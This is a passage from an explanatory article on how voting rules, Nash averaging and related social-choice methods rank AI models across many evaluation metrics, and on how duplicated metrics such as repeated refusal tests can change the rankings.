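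| Copeland | A 2, B 0, C −2 | B 2, C 0, A −2 |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Minimax (worst defeat) | A 0, B and C 3 | B 0, A 4, C 5 |

B replaces A in first place under every rule, although the refusal tests are only three of the seven metrics and not a majority on their own. The rules differ only in which methods they place second and third.

Rules with Tideman's guarantee do no better. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) lists two, ranked pairs and Schulze. Both always elect a model that beats every other model by majority, if there is one, so they elect A before the copying and B afterwards.

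The guarantee does help with a copied model. If the five-metric example gains a model B2 that ranks immediately below B on each metric, Borda gives B 10 points and A 9, so the copy makes B the winner. Under ranked pairs and Schulze, A stays first because it still beats every rival. Copeland, Kemeny and minimax also keep A first in this table, though Lanctot and colleagues note that Copeland and Kemeny lack the guarantee in general.

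A few rules ignore exact copies of a metric. Under *Pareto dominance*, A ranks above B only if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, so an exact copy adds no new condition. Noisy copies can still change the result, as they can with the worst-score ranking described earlier. If A is truly better than B and each of ten metrics has an independent 90% chance of showing it, A leads on all ten only about 35% of the time.

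With the other rules, someone has to correct for the copies before the vote. All four rules in the table work with fractional votes, so giving each refusal test a third of a vote restores the original results.

### What the proposals for benchmarks tested

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposed the Kemeny order as the ideal ranking for language benchmarks, partly because a 1978 theorem shows that Kemeny's rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. Two of these are that a model that beats every other must come first, and that if two separate sets of tasks produce the same order, the combined set must produce it too.

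The Kemeny order can take too long to compute. A computer can quickly check all 3,628,800 possible orders of ten models, but with more models there are soon too many to check, and finding the Kemeny order is NP-hard in general. Colombo and colleagues therefore used Borda as an approximation. Its order has at most five times as many disagreements with the metrics as the Kemeny order.

Kendall's tau between the Borda and mean-score rankings was 0.92 on GLUE (105 systems), 0.91 on its successor SuperGLUE (24 systems) and 0.82 on the multilingual benchmark XTREME (15 systems). On each benchmark, the same system came first under both rules, but the system ranked third on XTREME by mean score fell to sixth under Borda.

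Two further tests favoured Borda. In a simulation with 20 tasks, Colombo and colleagues replaced some tasks with ones that ranked the systems in reverse. Ranking by mean score put more than three quarters of the pairs of systems in the wrong order after two to five replacements, depending on the noise. A version of Borda that first ranked the systems within each task withstood about ten. The reversed tasks also had more widely spread scores than the others, which gave them more weight in the mean but did not affect the ranks that Borda uses. In the second test, using only a random subset of the tasks changed the Borda ranking less than it changed the mean ranking.

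Neither test involved copied tasks. If three of a suite's seven tasks measure refusal, a random subset will on average contain the same proportion of refusal tasks. A rule can therefore pass the second test by giving refusal the same excess weight every time.

*Vote'n'Rank* lets users choose among eight voting rules. Besides Borda, Copeland and minimax, they include plurality, which counts first places, and the threshold rule, which favours the system with the fewest last places. The choice of rule mattered most for systems with uneven results. Among 30 entries on GLUE, the human baseline was 15th by mean score but second under plurality, because people had the best score on several tasks.

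The rules also differ in how often they produce ties and how stable their rankings are as systems are added. Minimax left 21 of the 30 GLUE entries tied with another, Copeland left six, and Borda left none. When *Vote'n'Rank* added randomly chosen systems to the leaderboard one at a time, an addition changed the order of the existing systems about eight times per run under Borda and fewer than three times under Copeland.

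Using votes instead of means avoids the problem of combining metrics with different units, but it still requires deciding how much each metric should count. With equal weights, no SuperGLUE system beat all the others by majority. But for 10 of the 22 systems, *Vote'n'Rank* found a set of weights under which the system would win or tie every comparison.

### Filling gaps in the table

Missing scores cause extra trouble for Borda, which needs a complete ranking from each metric. Suppose C has no privacy score, and A did better than B. C could come first, second or third. Averaging the points over those three orders gives A 1.67, C 1 and B 0.33. Putting C last would be simpler but would treat an untested model as if it had scored worst.

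Copeland and minimax can skip any comparison that involves a missing score. *Vote'n'Rank* deleted scores at random to test how this affected the top seven systems. Copeland's ranking was the most stable on GLUE and SuperGLUE. Minimax was the least stable on VALUE, a video benchmark whose systems scored so similarly that one missing score could change the order.

Missing scores in real benchmarks aren't random, and ignoring them can favour a candidate with few scores. The human baseline on VALUE had results for only six of the 11 tasks. Both rules ranked it first because it beat every system on the available scores, but results on the other five tasks might have changed its rank. A developer who publishes only a model's best safety results could benefit in the same way.

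### Nash averaging: a game between models and tasks

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that handles copied tasks automatically. It illustrates the problem with three models and three tasks, then adds task 3b, a minor variant of task 3.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean of three | Task 3b | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.8 |
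| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.8 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

The variant reverses the whole ranking. *Nash averaging* replaces the equal weights with the solution of a game. One player chooses a model to make the score high, and the other chooses a task to make it low. Both may mix their choices, for example by picking one option 60% of the time and another 40%. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. The task player's equilibrium mix supplies the weights, and a model's Nash average is its mean score under those weights.

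With three tasks, the task player chooses task 1 with probability 23/33 (about 70%) and task 3 with probability 10/33. The models' weighted scores are

A: (23 × 89 + 10 × 76)/33 = 85.06

B: (23 × 85 + 10 × 85)/33 = 85.00

C: (23 × 79 + 10 × 99)/33 = 85.06

The model player can score at most 85.06 against this mix of tasks, and can guarantee that score by choosing A with probability 20/33 and C with probability 13/33. This mix of models scores 85.06 on tasks 1 and 3 and 85.5 on task 2, so the task player has no reason to use task 2.

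The model player's mix scores 85.3 on task 3b, also more than 85.06. Task 3b therefore gets no weight, and all three Nash averages stay the same. If task 3b were an exact copy of task 3, many equilibria would exist, each dividing the weight between the two copies differently. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even one, which would give each copy 15%.

The example also shows a drawback. Task 2 has no weight, with or without the variant, so C ties for first place even though it has its lowest score, 74, on that task. If the tasks were safety tests and task 2 covered weapons, most readers would want to know about that score.

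Lanctot and colleagues found that this happens with real data. On results for eight game-playing programs, Nash averaging used only four of 54 Atari games and put four programs in a tie for first. After they added a human and a program that moved at random, it again used four games, but only one was the same. On AgentBench, which tests language models as agents, it used two of the eight tasks. It put 86.5% of the weight on the only task on which GPT-4 wasn't first, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5.

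The method also needs scores on comparable scales. On raw Atari scores, the task player would put all the weight on a skiing game whose scores fall below −10,000. Rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 prevents this, but requires the choices about units that voting rules avoid.

Lanctot and colleagues also object to the aim of making copies irrelevant, because an evaluator then can't make a task count more by repeating it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to reject its weights. They also warn that a small change in the scores can change the weights abruptly.

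The task player looks for tasks that are hard for the best mix of models, whereas a real attacker looks for the weakness of the one model that someone has deployed. In the example, an attacker facing C would choose task 2. The task player is therefore an imperfect model of the adversary that safety evaluators might want.

### Extending the game

Nash averaging only works for two-player zero-sum games. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that a chatbot arena involves three choices: two competing models and a prompt. Such games can have many Nash equilibria, and there is no practical way to pick matching ones before and after someone adds a duplicate.

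Their method uses a looser kind of equilibrium. A coordinator uses a joint plan to randomly assign every player a choice, and no player can gain on average by ignoring the assignment and always making the same choice. A choice's *deviation gain* is what a player would gain on average by always making it instead of following the plan. The method searches for the plan that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible, fixes the gains that can't go any lower, then repeats the search for the rest. The resulting gains, all zero or negative, are the ratings. Marris and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a model, task or prompt leaves every other rating unchanged, so a developer couldn't raise a model's rating by submitting the same favourable prompt a thousand times.

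Most duplicates in real benchmarks are near-copies, such as reworded requests, but the proof covers only exact copies. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* handles near-copies by setting the weights before any vote or average. The designer places the tasks in a space where similar tasks lie close together. The method draws a ball of fixed radius around each task, splits any overlapping volume equally among the tasks whose balls cover it, and weights each task by its share of the total volume.

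In one dimension the balls are intervals. With three tasks and a radius of 1, suppose the first two tasks are a distance d ≤ 2 apart and the third is far from both. The first two intervals overlap by 2 − d. Each of those two tasks gets the length d that it doesn't share plus half the overlap, or 1 + d/2, while the third task gets 2.

| Distance between first two tasks | Weight of each | Weight of third task |
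|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copies) | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 49% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 or more | 33% | 33% |

The weights change gradually, so the designer doesn't have to choose a correlation cutoff above which two metrics count as one. Every task also keeps some weight, unlike in Nash averaging. But the designer has to supply the distances and the radius, and the results depend on both. Correlations between scores are the obvious source of distances, but they have the defects described earlier. Distances based on the tests' content would avoid those defects but require judgement.

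### One vote for each group

Designers who know which metrics belong together can use simpler arithmetic. *Vote'n'Rank* supports two versions of this, both similar to the grouping used in composite indicators. In *weighted aggregation*, each metric in a group of three counts as a third of a vote. In *two-step aggregation*, a vote within each group produces a ranking, and a final vote combines the groups' rankings.

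The two versions can disagree, much as a national popular vote can disagree with an electoral college. Suppose there are three groups of three metrics, and A beats B by two metrics to one in two groups but loses all three metrics in the third. A then wins two of the three groups but only four of the nine metrics.

| Group | Metrics for A | Metrics for B | Group winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 1 | A |
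| Truthfulness | 2 | 1 | A |
| Privacy | 0 | 3 | B |
| Total | 4 | 5 | A wins two groups |

B wins by 5/3 votes to 4/3 under weighted aggregation, but A wins by two groups to one under two-step aggregation. If the metrics within a group are near-copies, their rare disagreements are probably noise, which two-step aggregation removes. But if they measure different aspects of privacy, weighted aggregation preserves useful information by counting B's clean sweep of one group in full.

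*Vote'n'Rank* tried both versions on seven older language models, using Borda to combine task performance, computing resource use and social bias. Each task had four measures of resource use: power, run time, hours of processor use and estimated carbon emissions. All four tend to grow with the amount of computing, so they partly duplicate one another. When every measure counted equally, models designed to be small and efficient did best.

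The researchers then gave 40% of the weight to performance and 30% each to cost and bias. With weighted aggregation, the small model DistilBERT came first, followed by ALBERT and BERT. With two-step aggregation, the order was ALBERT, BERT, DistilBERT. ALBERT led only on bias and ranked in the middle on performance and cost. Grouping stopped the cost measures from dominating, but the winner still depended on the aggregation method, a choice few readers would notice.

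### Choosing a smaller set of metrics

Another way to deal with a table that has too many metrics is to keep only some of them. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) gives two definitions of what it means for a subset to represent the full set.

The first, *positional representation*, protects models from losing their good results. The designer chooses a group size g. For any model and any cut-off, such as the top three places, if at least g metrics in the full set rank the model within the cut-off, at least one metric in the subset must do so too. If at least 2g metrics do, the subset needs at least two, and so on. With 100 metrics and g = 10, a model that is first on 23 metrics must be first on at least two in the subset.

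The second definition, *positional proportionality*, also prevents exaggeration. For every model and cut-off, the share of metrics that rank the model above the cut-off must differ by at most ε between the subset and the full set. If a model is first on 20% of all metrics and ε is 0.04, it must be first on between 16% and 24% of the subset.

Proportionality is useful for voting because it keeps every model's average Borda score, on a scale from 0 to 1, within ε of its original value, so a model that leads another by more than 2ε in the full set also leads it in the subset. However, this guarantee can require many metrics. With m models, a subset of at most log(2m)/ε² metrics always suffices. For 20 models and ε = 0.1, that is about 369 metrics, more than most benchmarks have.

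In practice much smaller subsets work. For positional representation, Procaccia and colleagues use a *greedy* algorithm, which lists everything the subset must represent, then repeatedly picks the metric that covers the most remaining items. They tried it on 141 tasks from BIG-bench, 34 scenarios from HELM and 50 measures of hospital safety. In all three cases it found a subset smaller than the official short version, with a stricter guarantee. An exact search also found subsets that were smaller and more proportional than the official ones.

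Neither definition removes the effect of duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues expect that if the full set over-represents some type of metric, the subset will too. A perfectly proportional subset of the seven metrics in the table at the start of this section would still give refusal three sevenths of the votes.

Positional representation is looser, and in that table it doesn't determine the winner. With g = 3, two metrics are enough, and two pairs that satisfy the definition give different winners under Borda: refusal and truthfulness put B first, while jailbreak resistance and privacy put A first.

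The definitions also let designers name groups, such as languages or difficulty levels, that the subset must represent. But they still entitle a group with three times as many metrics to three times as many places. A designer who wants equal weight for refusal and privacy has to merge the duplicates first, then look for a representative subset of the resulting set.

### Stopping short of a full ranking

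Some methods avoid questionable comparisons by producing a *partial order*, which ranks one model above another only when there is a strong enough reason and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. Pareto dominance gives a partial order, but it can leave most or all pairs unranked. In the five-metric table, no model dominates another. With ten unrelated metrics, the chance that one of two models dominates the other is 0.2%.

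A less strict version ranks A above B if A wins under every reasonable set of weights. In the five-metric table, every pair has a majority of three to two. If each metric's weight may range from 16% to 24%, the three metrics that favour A over B always have at least 52% of the total weight, so A ranks above B. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the full order A, B, C. If the weights may range from 10% to 30%, the three metrics could have as little as 40%, and the method ranks no pair. The number of pairs it can rank therefore depends on the width of the range. Duplicate metrics still affect the result unless the designer sets a range for the combined weight of the refusal tests.

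Another option is to publish a shortlist. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside the group by majority. It always exists, and it contains a single model if one model beats all the others. In the HELM cycle between GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, it contains all three. This avoids imposing an arbitrary order on models in a cycle, but it doesn't show which model to choose from the shortlist, which can include the whole leaderboard. Duplicate metrics can change the Smith set because they can change the majorities. In the invented table, adding the two extra refusal tests changes it from A alone to B alone.

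*Maximal lotteries* also handle cycles by giving each model a probability instead of a rank. No other set of probabilities beats the chosen one on average in majority comparisons. A model that beats all the others gets 100%, and each of the three models in the HELM cycle gets a third.

Lanctot and colleagues turned the lottery into a tiered ranking. They put every model with a positive probability in the top tier, removed those models, and recomputed the lottery to find the next tier, repeating until every model was ranked. For 25 language models on AgentBench, this gave 17 tiers. The first six contained one model each, starting with GPT-4, and the seventh included ChatGLM and text-bison-001. The mean score barely separated text-bison-001 from text-davinci-002, which was alone in the sixth tier.

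Maximal lotteries are independent of clones in Tideman's sense, but duplicate metrics still add votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lotteries are also highly sensitive to differences between users and can favour models that fail on particular tasks or groups. It proposes *robust lotteries*, which gave more reliable win rates across annotators and a stable set of top models. A set of winners suits a company that can send different requests to different models, but is less useful to a company that can deploy only one.

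### Leaderboards for users who disagree

Methods for representing different users face a related problem, but their voters are people rather than metrics. LMArena uses the *Bradley–Terry model* to combine visitors' choices. This model gives each chatbot a single quality score and uses the difference between two chatbots' scores to predict how often one will beat the other. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, object that a single score can leave a large minority without any chatbot they like.

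In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f, so its top three are the minority's three least favourite models. They then describe a second population with the same win rate for every pair of models, but in which every user's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three serve those users well. Win rates alone can't distinguish the two populations, so a leaderboard needs each user to compare several pairs.

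They want a ranking to be *locally stable*, meaning that for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer any given model outside the top k to all the models in it. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third. Moving f up to third place solves the problem.

Their basic algorithm builds a shortlist in rounds, each adding models that suit many of the users whom earlier rounds left dissatisfied. Its proven guarantee is about 16 times weaker than full stability, so for a shortlist of 20 it only limits the dissatisfied share to about 80%. Results were much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 models from LMArena and simulated users whose preferences varied around the rankings for 20 categories of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top five, and for the top four when users within a category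 largely agreed. Two new ranking methods met it at every cut-off.

The method chooses which models to show each user based on earlier answers, so it can't simply reuse LMArena's existing votes. It also assumes that a user's preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next. Third place in the resulting ranking no longer implies that most users prefer that model to the one in fourth. In the example, f would be third although 60% of users consider it the worst of the six.

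If this method were applied with metrics in place of users, it would treat copied metrics as a large minority. In the seven-metric table, the three refusal tests make up 43% of the voters, more than the one third that entitles a group of voters to a place in the top three of a longer leaderboard. Merging the tests into one metric lowers their share to 20%, which is below that threshold.
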